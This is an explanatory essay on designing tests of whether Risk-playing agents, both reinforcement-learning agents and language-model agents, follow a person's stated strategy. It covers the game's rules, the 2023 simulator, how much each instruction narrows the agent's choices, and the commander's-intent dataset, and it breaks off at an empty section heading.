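# Testing whether game-playing agents follow a person's stated strategy, using Risk and similar board games

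## What the test asks and why Risk is used for it

Risk is a board game of world conquest, invented in 1957, in which players occupy territories with troops and fight over them with dice. Computer scientists have long written programs, called agents, that try to win it. Some researchers now use the game to test whether an agent follows a person's stated strategy. The person tells the agent what to pursue and what to avoid, the agent plays, and the researchers compare its moves with those instructions.

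*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such an instruction. On a map with five continents named after colours, a player puts all 14 starting troops on Purple, seven of them on the territory where an army from Red would arrive. The player then explains, in a paragraph of ordinary English, that the plan is to protect Purple, deal with the black player first because fighting two people at once would be too much, and leave Red for later.

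Suppose an agent plays on from that position and holds Purple throughout. The grey player has only five troops on Red's three territories, and whoever owns a whole continent gets extra troops every turn, so the agent pushes through Green into Red early on and spends the middle of the game fighting grey and black at the same time. It wins the game but breaks two of the three instructions.

This game would count as a success in a win rate, which measures only how games end. Whether the agent played as told depends on its moves throughout the game. An agent could also follow all three instructions and still lose because of bad dice rolls.

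Work on Risk has often measured only winning. Carr (2020), in *Using Graph Convolutional Networks and TD(λ) to play the game of Risk*, trained an agent that won 35% of its games against five of the best built-in opponents in Lux Delux, a computer version of Risk. An even share among six players would be about 17%. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, had four language models play full games against each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 against GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Ekne reasonably gives wins the most weight, because the instructions told the agents to win. Neither result measures whether these agents could carry out someone else's plan.

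The result of a game can also affect how human judges see the play. In *Towards the Design of User-Centric Strategy Recommendation Systems for Collaborative Human-AI Tasks*, Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2023) showed people demonstrations of agents following different Risk strategies. In their main study, they stopped each demonstration after two turns because they worried that people who saw a strategy fail would be less willing to admit that it matched their own way of playing.

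### The rules of Risk

The *Game Guide* to the 2015 edition describes a board of 42 territories in six continents. Two territories are neighbours if they share a border or if a sea-line joins them. The classic game opens with a draft, in which players take turns claiming empty territories with one troop each. Once every territory is claimed, they take turns adding their remaining starting troops to territories they hold, and they may place as many as they like on one territory. The draft happens once, before normal turns begin.

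A turn has three phases:

- **Reinforce.** The player receives one new troop for every three territories held, ignoring fractions, and never fewer than three. Each continent that the player owns completely at the start of the turn brings a bonus on top. Someone with 14 territories and no continent gets four troops.
- **Attack.** The player may attack any neighbouring enemy territory from a territory with at least two troops, as many times as they wish, or not at all.
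- **Move troops.** The player may shift troops from one territory to one other, through a chain of territories they own.

A player who captures at least one territory during a turn also earns a card. Players can trade sets of three cards for more troops. The first set that anyone trades in is worth four troops and the sixth is worth 15, so armies tend to grow as the game goes on.

Dice settle every attack. The attacker rolls up to three dice and the defender up to two, one for each troop committed. The players compare their highest dice, then their next highest if both rolled at least two dice, and whoever has the lower die in each pair loses a troop. The defender wins ties. When the attacker rolls three dice and the defender rolls two, the defender loses two troops about 37% of the time, the attacker loses two about 29% of the time, and each side loses one otherwise. A large army therefore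 has an advantage in a long battle, but a well-judged attack can still fail. Once the last defending troop is gone, the attacker moves in and must leave at least one troop behind.

A player with no troops left is out of the game, and whoever eliminated them takes their cards. In the classic game, a player wins by capturing all 42 territories.

That last rule conflicts with the example's instruction to stay off Red. Tambwekar and colleagues use a smaller board of 21 territories, but a player must still hold all of them to win, so an agent cannot win without eventually taking Red. The player wrote of avoiding Red "for now", and a fair check would need to define when "now" ends. In Ekne's main games, a player won by controlling 65% of the territories. Under that rule, an agent could win on the smaller board without entering Red, because the other four continents contain 18 of its 21 territories.

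### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well things went, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick a move given the current state of the game.

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which is about hazards and not the board game, defines a language-model agent as a language model plus software that lets it act on its surroundings. In Risk, the software describes the board to the model and carries out the moves that the model writes.

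Both are learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training. A scripted agent instead follows rules that a programmer wrote for the game. Learning to win does not teach either learned agent to follow a particular person's plan. The simulator that Tambwekar and colleagues built offers a choice of four ready-made rewards, which cover winning, lasting more turns, and completing valid moves and phases. None of them rewards the agent for keeping off Red because someone asked it to, so a researcher who wants that behaviour has to add it.

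### Strategic intent and where the idea comes from

The player in the example supplied strategic intent, which is what a person wants from the agent's play as a whole. Tambwekar and colleagues take the idea from the military practice of commander's intent. A commander cannot foresee everything that will happen in an operation, and so tells subordinates its purpose and what success would look like. Subordinates who understand this can act without further orders when the plan fails. Intent is useful for instructing a machine for much the same reason, because a game of Risk contains far more decisions than anyone would want to dictate.

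The researchers divide intent into goals and constraints so that a program can use it. A goal is something the agent should pursue to a stated degree. "Keep our troops close together" is one of six goals, and the player rates each from −100 (pursuing it would ruin the strategy) to 100 (the strategy depends on it). A constraint is a condition the play must meet, such as having no troops on Red.

In the example, the instructions about Purple and Red are constraints, while fighting one opponent at a time is a goal. The imagined agent clearly violated a constraint by entering Red too early. It also fell short of the goal by fighting grey and black together, and how serious this was depends on how much the player cared about the goal and how long the agent fought both.

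Even this short paragraph of strategy is hard to translate accurately into constraints. The researchers' model answer includes a constraint that the player must place at least seven troops to defend a country effectively. The player had said only that Purple felt safe with seven troops on one of its territories, and had put five and two on the others. If the constraint applies to every territory, the player's own draft violates it.

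A list of goals and constraints also omits the reason behind an instruction, which matters a good deal in the military original. The player wanted to avoid Red because it looked like the hardest continent to control. If grey later stripped Red of troops, that reason would no longer hold, and a sensible lieutenant might move in and expect the commander to approve. A program checking for troops on Red would record a violation. It seems right to begin with the literal check, since different researchers can repeat it and agree on the result, but it measures obedience to the stated terms, which is narrower than good judgement about what the commander wanted.

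### The case for Risk

The main argument for using Risk is that people can try to win it in very different ways. A cautious player may place troops on a single continent and defend it, while an aggressive one spreads out and looks for battles. These differences show on the map within a turn or two. Dodeja and colleagues wrote eight strategies and scripted an agent to play each one. They also point out that Risk has much simpler rules than computer strategy games such as StarCraft, so people can form and interpret strategies without much expertise. They add that its dice give it some of the uncertainty of real tasks.

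Ekne adds that a single turn requires several linked decisions, including where to place troops, whether to start a chain of attacks and when to stop. An agent that writes a convincing plan still has to carry it out over many such turns, which shows whether it can play strategically or only sound strategic.

Risk also produces a record that a program can read exactly. At every moment each territory has an owner and a number of troops, and each move has a type, a starting point and, where relevant, a target and a troop count. A program can therefore check whether the agent had troops on Red on turn four without relying on anyone's judgment.

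There is limited evidence that ordinary people can recognise a strategy when they see one. Dodeja and colleagues asked participants how they would act in a few imagined Risk situations, matched each person to one of the eight strategies, and showed them that strategy and its opposite, each with a simulation of an agent playing it. The 15 people in the final analysis rated the matching strategy 5.18 out of 7 for alignment with their own and the opposite one 3.93, a statistically significant difference. This result came only after several pilot rounds, in which three people who saw the strategies one after the other rated both highly, and five who saw them side by side preferred the opposite strategy on average. For the final version, the researchers recruited people with some experience of strategy games and had them explain their choices first. We can therefore infer fairly little about novices,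 and the researchers say they cannot be certain that every participant understood the game.

The case for Risk also assumes, among other things, that the contrasting strategies are all reasonable ways to play against the given opponents. If an instruction makes winning nearly hopeless, an agent may depart from it just because it is a bad instruction. An agent that never received the instruction would also appear to follow it if it matched the best way to win. Useful instructions fall between these extremes, and which ones do will depend on the map and the other players.

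A second assumption is that the draft, the initial placement of troops, can stand in for a player's overall strategy. Tambwekar and colleagues treat it this way because it does so much to determine what the player can do later. This is reasonable up to a point, but an agent can draft exactly as the player wished and still go wrong afterwards, as the imagined agent did.

### The experiment that is missing

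Tambwekar and colleagues built their simulator so that people could tell an agent their intent and then check whether the trained agent had satisfied it. In their experiments, a model reads a written strategy and works out its goals and constraints, which is the step before training. They left training the agent for future work.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a learned agent a person's stated strategy, had it play full games of Risk, and checked the record of play against that strategy. The agents that Dodeja and colleagues used followed stated strategies only because someone had scripted them to.

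The closest later work on Risk is *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory at Georgia Tech. It uses a language model to turn a person's strategy into constraints and a search procedure to discard candidate moves that break them. The main Risk experiment covers only the draft. In a separate study, 18 people described a strategy and received plans for all three phases of a turn. One version of the system tried to follow the strategy, another tried only to win, and another deliberately worked against the strategy.

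Participants rated the first version as significantly better aligned with their strategy than either of the others. Their ratings of the win-only and hostile versions did not differ significantly. With only eighteen participants, the study cannot show that these two were equally bad, but the result does suggest that an agent that only plays to win can look quite disobedient to the person who instructed it. The study measured alignment by participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, not by checking the agent's moves. The language model also had no training in Risk, and an agent trained in the game might behave differently.

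Researchers have gone further in other games. *From Winning to Understanding*, a 2026 benchmark that uses the video game Red Alert, scores language models on human tactical instructions such as "surround the enemy" as well as on their matches. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) came nearest to the missing experiment in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to obey commands in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, and used a program to check whether it had met each one. A second program chose the commands from a fixed list of 16, so the experiment did not involve a person's strategy. By the end of training, the agent met the criterion for the "offense" command about 79% of the time. Yet the army's average position was practically the same in matched games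 with and without that command.

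## Choosing and setting up the game

A tester running the missing experiment first has to choose a version of Risk. Researchers have changed the map, the number of players, the way to win and the available moves, usually to make games shorter or easier for an agent to learn. These changes matter more here than in a test of winning, because some versions remove decisions that a person might want to give instructions about.

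### What each feature of the game adds

Instructions about territory are easy to check on the map, but the same instruction can require much more work in one continent than in another. *Territorial Conflict as a Cellular Automaton* (2026) reports how many territories in each continent touch another continent on the standard board. Australia has one, South America two, North America and Africa three each, Europe four and Asia five. "Protect the borders" therefore means guarding one territory in Australia and five in Asia.

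With several opponents, a tester can check an instruction such as "fight one player at a time", which is meaningless in a two-player game. But the grey player may attack while the agent is fighting black, and the agent then fights both without having chosen to. Counting only the battles that the agent started would avoid blaming it for this, but would also excuse an agent that invited the attack by leaving its border weak.

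The separate phases help researchers locate a mistake. For example, they can see from the record that an agent reinforced the right border and then attacked the wrong neighbour. Decisions in different phases are also linked, so a poor choice in one phase can spoil the next.

An agent can attempt what the person asked and fail because of the dice, so the tester has to decide whether an instruction to take Green concerns the attempt or the result. The game lasts long enough for instructions about timing, such as "leave Red for later", to matter, but it may have fewer turns than a tester expects. Ekne's 32 four-player championship games left 946 saved turn summaries, about 30 per game, or seven or eight per player. In a game that short, "later" may never come unless the tester ties it to a particular turn.

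Classic Risk has very little hidden information, mainly the cards in other players' hands. This helps the tester because the agent and the checking program have access to almost the same information. In versions that limit what players can see, an agent may break a constraint without knowing it, so the tester needs to record both what the agent could see and the true position.

If players can negotiate, instructions can also cover promises, such as "make no deals with black". But promises are made in words, so a person or another language model has to interpret them. The test then loses some of the exactness that troop counts provide and that made Risk attractive.

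### The 2023 simulator

Tambwekar and colleagues built the version of Risk closest to what this test needs. They adapted an existing program so that a reinforcement-learning agent could play every phase. Green and Purple have five territories each, Yellow and Blue have four each, and Red has three.

They named the continents after colours to keep people's associations with real countries out of their strategies. Neutral names may also help when testing language models, which have probably been trained on a good deal of advice about Risk. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) chose nine games for testing language models in *GAMEBENCH*. They excluded games with published strategy guides or online forums about playing better, because they wanted to test reasoning on unfamiliar games. This rule would exclude Risk. They also suggest comparing familiar games with slightly altered versions. Renaming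 the continents is one such alteration, although any model would still recognise the rules.

The links between continents are a larger change. Tambwekar and colleagues list 11 of them, and troops can cross only in the direction listed. Green D and Red A connect both ways, as do Purple A and Green E, but the other seven links run one way. Red has four links out and one in, while Purple has one out and three in.

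Two opponents that follow fixed rules draft first, and the agent then places its 14 troops on any of the empty territories. The simulator can load any of the 15 prepared opponent drafts that the researchers showed to people when collecting strategies. It can also load the draft that one of those people made, so a tester can start an agent from exactly the position the person was describing and examine only what it does afterwards.

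Each action consists of an action type, a source territory, a target territory and a number of troops. Drafting and reinforcing use only the action type and source territory. In an attack, the number is how many troops will advance if the attack succeeds. A checking program that treated it as the size of the attacking force would misinterpret the record.

The agent receives the state of the game as a list of numbers, which the simulator can write in six ways. The shortest has 54 entries, 42 of them about the opponents' territories. A longer one, with 132, marks whether each territory belongs to the player, to either opponent or to nobody, and adds troop counts and continent ownership. Two others are rescaled copies of these. Another adds the current phase, for 134 entries, and the longest, with 298, also shows where a player can attack or move.

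None of these lists includes the person's instruction. An agent that receives only the board as input cannot distinguish a person who wants to avoid Red from one who wants to conquer it. A researcher would have to train a separate agent for each strategy or add the strategy to the input.

The simulator has four reward functions. The simplest depends only on winning or losing. Two others reward the agent for every turn it plays, and one of these also penalizes losing. The fourth, which the researchers recommend, rewards successful actions, completed phases and winning, with winning weighted ten times as heavily as the rest.

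An agent's rewards could produce habits that look like a strategy. An agent that earns a reward every turn may learn to drag games out, which resembles caution. One that earns a reward for each successful action may attack more than it needs to. If a person had asked that agent for few battles, it would seem to be ignoring the request because of how it was rewarded.

### The size of one decision

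In the example that Tambwekar and colleagues give, grey and black have already taken ten of the 21 territories, which leaves 11 for the player's 14 troops. To count the possible placements, imagine the troops as 14 dots in a row and insert ten dividers, so that each group of dots goes to one territory. A group may be empty. Every placement then corresponds to a choice of which ten of the 24 positions hold dividers:

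C(24, 10) = 24! / (10! × 14!) = 1,961,256

The instructions from the example rule out very different numbers of these placements. All 1,961,256 placements satisfy "no troops on Red", because Grey holds all of Red and nobody else can draft there. About 94% satisfy "troops on Purple", which fails only in the 116,280 placements that put all 14 troops on the eight free territories outside Purple. Only 120 placements put all the troops on Purple, as the player did.

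An agent that picked a placement at random from the full list would satisfy both constraints about 94% of the time, so a perfect score on them in the draft is almost no evidence that the agent used the person's instructions.

The wording of a constraint can greatly change how many placements satisfy it. For the constraint about seven troops, 213,873 placements (about 11%) pass if one territory with at least seven troops is enough, but only 66 pass if every territory the player occupies needs at least seven.

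Each later decision has fewer options. A player with 14 territories and four new troops can place them in 2,380 ways. But attacks and a final move follow, which multiplies the possible turns. Blomqvist (2020), in *Playing the Game of Risk with an AlphaZero Agent*, cites two estimates by Michael Wolf of how many positions a player can reach in one turn of the standard game, 10³³ and 10⁸⁵. The usual figures are about 31 for chess and 250 for Go. Wolf's estimates are far apart, but even the lower one is too large for anyone to list the possible turns and mark each as obedient or disobedient in advance, so the tester has to write general checks and apply them to the turns the agent actually plays.

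### How early choices limit later ones

An instruction can become impossible to follow during the draft, before normal play begins. For example, if the person wants at least seven of the agent's 14 troops on Purple E, the agent can no longer comply once it has placed eight elsewhere, because only six are left.

The one-way links create a less obvious problem in the player's plan. The player drafted on Purple C, D and E, and black holds the other two Purple territories. Purple leads only to Green, and Green leads only back to Purple or on to Red. An agent that starts from this draft and stays off Red can therefore never hold more than the ten territories of Purple and Green.

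It also cannot eliminate black, because black has troops on Blue and the only route there from this draft runs through Red. "Beat black first" and "avoid Red for now" are compatible only if "now" ends before black is eliminated, or if grey takes Blue from black. The player probably did not notice this, and an agent that entered Red to reach black would have a reasonable defence.

The same map makes the agent look more obedient early on than it is. From Purple C, D and E, the agent can attack only black at first, so even an agent that had never received the instruction would start by fighting black and staying off Red.

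An agent's early choices in a turn can also limit its later ones. Blomqvist noticed that when a trained network always chose its highest-ranked option, it often attacked until it had no attacks left. This left single troops scattered across its territories and nothing to move in the final phase. Such an agent could not strengthen a border at the end of its turn, however well it understood the request, and a tester who scored only the final phase would miss that the earlier attacks were the cause.

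Simplified rules can have a similar effect. In the 2023 simulator, a battle continues until one side has lost, so the agent cannot break off an attack that is going badly. Blomqvist's version works the same way and then moves all but one of the winning troops forward. In *Expert Iteration for Risk*, Gnecco Heredia and Cazenave also had their agent put all its new troops on a single territory each turn.

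Some Risk programs restrict the available moves, which is a sensible way to make the game easier to learn. But these restrictions can rule out strategies a person might ask for, such as spreading reinforcements evenly or keeping a reserve behind the front line. The tester should check every instruction against the available moves beforehand and drop any that no legal play could satisfy.

### The board and the end of the game

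Games on small boards take less computation and are easier to inspect, but a board can be too small. Gnecco Heredia and Cazenave tested their agent on six territories in three continents, with bonuses of one, four and nine troops. Any competent player would try to take the nine-troop continent or stop someone else from taking it. Telling an agent to take it would therefore show almost nothing about whether the agent follows instructions, and telling it to stay away would be close to telling it to lose. The standard board allows many more plans, but its turns are enormous and it uses place names that a language model has seen before. The 21-territory board seems a reasonable compromise, provided the tester first works through the links between its territories.

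The victory condition matters at least as much. Full conquest, which Alrashedy and colleagues also require, conflicts with any permanent instruction to stay out of a continent. A tester may want that conflict, to see whether the agent gives up the win or the instruction. The person then has to say which matters more, because otherwise neither choice counts as disobedience.

Ekne's target of 65% removes much of the conflict. On the standard board, the target is 28 of 42 territories, and a player who never enters Asia, the largest continent, can still take 30. Avoiding both Asia and Australia leaves only 26, so two instructions that each allow a win can rule one out when combined. On the 21-territory board, the target is 14. An agent that starts in Yellow or Blue could reach it without entering Red, but one that starts from the example's Purple draft could not.

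An agent may also be most likely to drop its instructions when it is about to win. In Ekne's games, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the winning goal in about 40% of its written plans when it held fewer than ten territories, and in all of them once it held 20 or more. It had no competing instruction to drop, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to score late turns separately from early ones.

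A third possibility is to give each player a secret objective. The tester can then choose objectives that fit the person's strategy in some games and clash with it in others, and compare how closely the agent follows the strategy in each case.

A tester who cares only about compliance could instead stop every game after a fixed number of turns. Agents that survive would then have the same number of turns to follow their instructions, but if a game stops early, the tester cannot see what an agent does when victory is close.

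### Cooperate to Compete

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a variant of Risk around secret objectives and bargaining. Four players compete for 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement across the board. To win, a player must capture two assigned regions that lie diagonally opposite each other. There are only two such pairs, so at least two of the four players must have the same objective.

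Players see only the territories they own or border, and they learn of an action only if they took it or were its target. At the start of each turn, a player gets two new troops, plus two for every region they hold, and must put them all on one territory. The player can then attack (except on their first turn), move troops, send up to two troops to support a rival, and open one private conversation of at most eight messages. Players can promise anything in these conversations, and the rules don't require them to keep their word.

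This design suits instructions about other players, such as "support blue until green is weak". It is less suitable for instructions about how to arrange a defence, because there are few territories and all new troops arrive in one place.

Negotiation also makes players' behavior harder to measure. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract some of their measures from the conversations. To decide whether an AI player had been deceptive, they relied on the private reasoning it wrote, and they had nothing comparable for human players.

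Language models can at least play this version competently. Human participants won 41.5% of their 82 games against three AI opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, a difference that is not statistically significant. The participants were 40 students and faculty members from one university, so they were educated beginners more than experts. The researchers also changed some agents' prompts to alter how they negotiated, but they did this to study what wins games, not to convey a person's plan.

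### Other games

Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, has no dice, so bad rolls can't explain a failed plan. But players reveal their orders simultaneously and depend heavily on each other's promises, so when a plan fails, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or an ally abandoned it. O'Neill and colleagues also argue that the game is so complex that planning ability matters more than coordination between players.

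Freeciv, a free computer game about building a civilisation, adds cities, research and trade. It would support richer instructions than Risk, but the tester would have to write checks for many more kinds of action.

Real-time games have no turns to divide the record of play, so the tester has to decide how near an army must stay to its target, and for how long, before the agent counts as having followed the strategy.

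Real-time games have much stronger trained agents. Straka and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* presents an agent that learned by playing against itself. The agent reached first place on a public one-on-one leaderboard of more than 5,000 players of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with much hidden information.

### How well self-play agents play Risk

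No published self-play agent for Risk appears to come close to that level. Blomqvist trained one on the standard map with two active players and a passive neutral player. Search with the trained network won 72.5% of its games against the same search without it. Further training did not clearly improve the agents, and people regularly beat them. The agents had particular trouble judging when to stop attacking.

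The agent that Gnecco Heredia and Cazenave trained on a six-territory map quickly learned which territories to claim in the draft. After the draft, it played worse than an opponent moving at random. It sometimes stopped attacking when it was clearly ahead, or piled up troops without using them. Carr's agent, which did well against strong computer opponents, learned from games between built-in players rather than from self-play.

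Self-play may still work for Risk. Blomqvist had limited computing power, and Gnecco Heredia and Cazenave let their network choose moves without any search, which they think may have held it back. The success in Generals.io also suggests that hidden information and long games do not by themselves make self-play fail.

If an agent plays badly, a tester can mistake its incompetence for disobedience. For example, if the person asks for few battles and the agent has never learned when to stop attacking, it will break the instruction whether or not the instruction affected it. The tester should therefore confirm that an agent can handle the relevant phase before giving it a strategy. These results are also a reason to distrust tests that cover only the draft, since that seems to be the easiest part of Risk to learn.

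### What to fix and record before play

Published descriptions of these games contain small contradictions, so a tester should save the program and the exact prompts as well as the written rules. O'Neill and colleagues give the bonus for eliminating an opponent as two troops in their text and three in their table of settings. Tambwekar and colleagues describe a map with 21 territories in five continents, while Alrashedy and colleagues describe one with 21 territories in six continents.

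Mistakes in the prompt can also reach the agents. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) uses Peril, a game modelled on Risk. The prompt that introduces the game to the language models gives the number of zones as seven but lists only six, which could confuse an agent instructed to occupy a certain number of zones.

Before the first game, the tester should settle and write down:

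- the map, with the direction of every link, the continent bonuses and the names that the agent will see
- the starting position, including who drafts first, whether the agent makes its own draft, and how players take territories that nobody has claimed (eight are still empty after the draft in the example)
- the opponents, by their rules or exact model versions, and the order of play, which Ekne rotated between games
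- the moves on offer, including whether an agent can split its reinforcements or break off a battle
- the way to win and any limit on turns
- the agent's reward function or full prompt
- the time allowed for each decision, and what the program does when an agent runs out of time or proposes an illegal move
- the person's instructions, with the turn on which each starts and ends, how much each matters compared with winning, and whether the person may revise them during play

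Time limits deserve attention because the program may make a default move when an agent is too slow. If that move puts troops on Red, the violation should not count as the agent's decision. Ekne gave agents 90 seconds to plan, 90 seconds to carry out a turn and 15 seconds to place troops, and counted invalid moves and fallbacks separately from wins.

The program should save the full position before and after every action, the action itself, the dice and any messages between players. If the game limits what players can see, the program should also save the agent's view. A tester who later finds a mistake in a check can then correct the check and score the same games again.

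## Getting the intent from a person

After choosing a game, the tester needs to record what the person wants in a form that a program can check. People usually explain a strategy in ordinary language, so someone has to translate it, and a mistake in the translation will later look like the agent's mistake. For example, if the player said to avoid Red but the translator wrote down Blue, an agent that follows the record perfectly will disobey the player.

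### The commander's intent dataset

The main collection of stated Risk strategies comes from the Georgia Tech laboratory that built the 21-territory simulator. Tambwekar, Vaska and colleagues (2022), in *Commander's Intent*, described how they gathered it, and the laboratory's 2023 paper on translating strategic intent uses the same data. The participants came from two crowdsourcing websites and did not need to know Risk. Each of them went through these steps:

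1. Read a tutorial on the rules and take a quiz. (The researchers added the quiz halfway through the study to get better answers.)
2. Look at a map on which two imaginary opponents have already placed their troops, and place 14 troops on the empty territories.
3. Rate six goals from −100 to 100.
4. Choose from nine constraint templates and fill in the blanks, giving at least three constraints and at most eight.
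5. Describe the strategy in at least 200 characters of ordinary English.

Participants repeated the last four steps for five of the 15 maps. After removing careless and mistaken answers, the researchers had 1,053 examples from 230 people. The average description has 99 words and comes with 5.62 constraints.

Nobody played on from these positions, so the people who wrote the plans in the dataset never had to carry them out. Some of them may have learned the rules only that day.

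The six goals are:

- surround enemy territories
- occupy as many countries as possible (the form calls territories "countries")
- keep troops close together
- fight as many battles as possible
- fortify the borders of continents the player controls
- fight opponents one at a time

Four of the constraint templates have a blank for the name of a continent:

- I must have troops on ___
- I must not have troops on ___
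- I must be able to get to ___ in one move
- I need to protect the borders of ___

The other five have a blank for a number:

- a total of at least ___ troops to defend a continent
- at least ___ troops to defend a country effectively
- at least ___ countries
- troops on at least ___ continents
- troops on at most ___ continents

This form covers a good deal of what people say about Risk, but no template refers to a particular opponent, a single territory or a turn. The player who wanted to protect Purple also wanted to deal with black first. On the form, that second preference becomes a high rating for fighting opponents one at a time, which an agent could satisfy just as well by starting with grey. "Avoid Red for now" becomes "I must not have troops on Red", with no indication that the restriction is temporary.

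A player can also give a rating of 100 both to occupying as many countries as possible and to keeping troops close together, without being asked which takes priority when they conflict. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the templates may have influenced the strategies people came up with.

### Working back from the text

Tambwekar and colleagues then tested how well people and language models could recover the goals and constraints from a description, using 30 examples they had held back. They recruited 114 new people and showed each of them one worked example, then three of the 30 texts along with the players' troop placements. Two graders removed poor answers, such as one requiring troops on Blue when the player had none there, or one asking for at least two continents and at most one. That left 270 answers.

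The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters, on the rest of the dataset and compared it with these people. The 2023 paper adds GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to the comparison.

| Translator | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, trained on the dataset | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
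| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat people by a statistically significant margin on both measures. But both scores are inflated, because a translator can earn some of the points without reading the text.

For goals, the researchers divided the scale from −100 to 100 into five equal ranges and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the same range as the player's rating. A translator who picked ranges at random would get an average of 1.2 of the six goals right, and people scored only 0.67 higher.

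A translator who knew how players usually rated the goals would do better than random, since players gave more positive ratings than negative ones. For example, many players rated keeping troops together above 60, and the trained model was more accurate on that goal than on most others. The model could learn these tendencies from hundreds of examples, while the human translators had only one.

The form has eight slots for constraints, and players left an average of 2.38 of them empty. In the 2023 paper's worked example, an empty slot counts as correct if the player also left it empty. A completely blank form would therefore score about 2.4 out of 8 on average, only about 1.4 points below GPT-3.5. A new study should score the filled slots separately.

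The model was better than people at predicting how this group of players had filled in this form, though it got fewer than half of the goals right. This is a narrower result than the researchers' conclusion that their model interprets strategies better than people do. The comparison is also mainly of historical interest now, because both models are several generations old.

### More recent figures

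Alrashedy and colleagues use the dataset to test a planning method that extracts constraints. They report a precision of 0.82 (the share of extracted constraints that are correct) and a recall of 0.81 (the share of correct constraints that the method finds). They ran the method with several language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

These figures look much better than those from the translation study, but they measure whether the extracted constraints match where the player put troops, not whether they match the constraints on the player's form. The extracted constraints are orders such as "Place 3 troops on Green C", so a method could score well and still miss that the player wanted to protect a border or stay off Red later in the game. The map also makes matches easier, because players can draft only on empty territories.

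The researchers reviewed 100 examples and attributed most of the errors to ambiguous descriptions or unclear goals. In some of the failures they publish, however, the method seems to have interpreted the text adequately, and the problem is with the answer it was supposed to match.

One player wrote of needing to defend "major areas like Purple and Yellow" and of placing troops there. The method put eight troops on Purple and six on Yellow, which counted as wrong because the player had put 11 of the 14 troops on Green and Blue, two on Purple and one on Yellow. Another player called Red "the place to go" but put nine troops on Blue and only two on Red, while the method put all 14 on Red.

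In a third case, the player's description was fairly precise for anyone who read it with the map in hand, though the researchers list it as vague. The player wanted one territory on each of three continents, to be able to attack Purple from two different continents. Only three territories outside Purple lead into it: Red B, Blue C and Green E. The player had chosen Red B, Blue C and one territory on Purple itself. The method chose the right three continents, but its territories on Red and Blue have no link to Purple.

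A tester cannot always treat the text, the form or the placements as the player's true intent. When these conflict, the player may have written carelessly, misread the map or changed plans partway through, and the tester can no longer ask.

### How the labels became noisy

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers collected the data. Participants wrote their descriptions after filling in the form, and the instructions encouraged them to mention their goals and constraints. The texts are therefore probably closer to the templates than spontaneous explanations would be, which makes them easier to translate.

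The researchers also edited some answers. If a player's text mentioned a constraint that was missing from the form, they added it to the form, and they also made the opposite correction. They fixed apparent slips, such as "Red" where the player seemed to mean "Blue". This was a sensible way to make a cleaner training set, but the text and the form now agree more often than they did in the players' original answers.

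Requiring at least three constraints may also have added noise. A player with one firm rule had to come up with two more, and the form doesn't show which rule mattered to the player and which were added only to reach three.

Ratings are even harder to interpret. One person may give 60 to a fairly important goal, while another gives more than 50 only to essential goals. The five ranges add an arbitrary boundary at 60, so a rating of 61 counts as the same answer as 100 but a different answer from 59. Tambwekar and colleagues think these personal scales help explain why their model did worse on goals than on constraints.

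The researchers also found that players often left out of their descriptions goals they had rated between −20 and 20. If a description doesn't mention battles, a translator can't tell whether the player was indifferent to them or forgot to mention them. The troop placements sometimes help, because a player who has put every troop on one continent may see no need to write that the troops should stay together. When the researchers removed the placements from the model's input, its accuracy on constraints fell from 68.2% to 65.2%.

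When testing an agent, it seems safest to use only the constraints on which the player's text and form agree, and to avoid reading much into small differences between ratings. Dodeja and colleagues used three levels for each goal (unfavourable, neutral and favourable), which loses some detail but probably little that people can report reliably. A tester who wants the full scale could ask each player to rate the same goals again a day later. If a player's own ratings move by 30 points, a 20-point miss by the agent should not count as an error.

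### Forms and follow-up questions

The simplest way to avoid translation errors is to use the player's completed form as the instruction. The tester then has an exact record, and Alrashedy and colleagues have since written a formula for each goal and constraint, so a program can score each one directly. A form on a computer can also reject contradictions as the player enters them, such as troops on at least two continents and at most one.

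But a form can record only what its designer thought of, and people misread forms. For example, some of the human translators in the 2022 study confused countries with continents. An agent that gets the strategy from a form also doesn't have to understand what the person said, which is one of the harder parts of following a person's strategy.

A questionnaire suits players who cannot easily put a strategy into words on a blank form. Dodeja and colleagues used one to match people to strategies. Each question shows a position and offers two choices, such as attacking three enemy territories in a row or occupying empty ones on another continent. The answer determines the next question, and after three questions the player reaches one of the eight ready-made strategies.

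This method gives every player a complete and consistent strategy, but the strategy may not be exactly what the player intended. A player who wants to avoid Red until turn five cannot say so and gets whichever of the eight strategies comes closest.

Follow-up questions would be more useful after a free-form description, when they could fill particular gaps. The player in the Purple example could answer "When may the agent enter Red?" in a few words, which would settle an ambiguity that better translation cannot. The 2023 paper proposes dialogue over several rounds as future work.

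Alrashedy and colleagues built something close to this for their user study. The player types a strategy into a chat window, the system proposes a plan, and the player accepts it or asks for changes. On later turns, the player can keep the strategy or give a new one.

Planning with the agent is natural, but it complicates a test. A player may adopt a reasonable plan that the agent suggests, and the agent then gets credit for following its own idea. The tester should save the player's wording before the agent proposes anything, and treat each later change as a new instruction.

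### How people respond to recommended strategies

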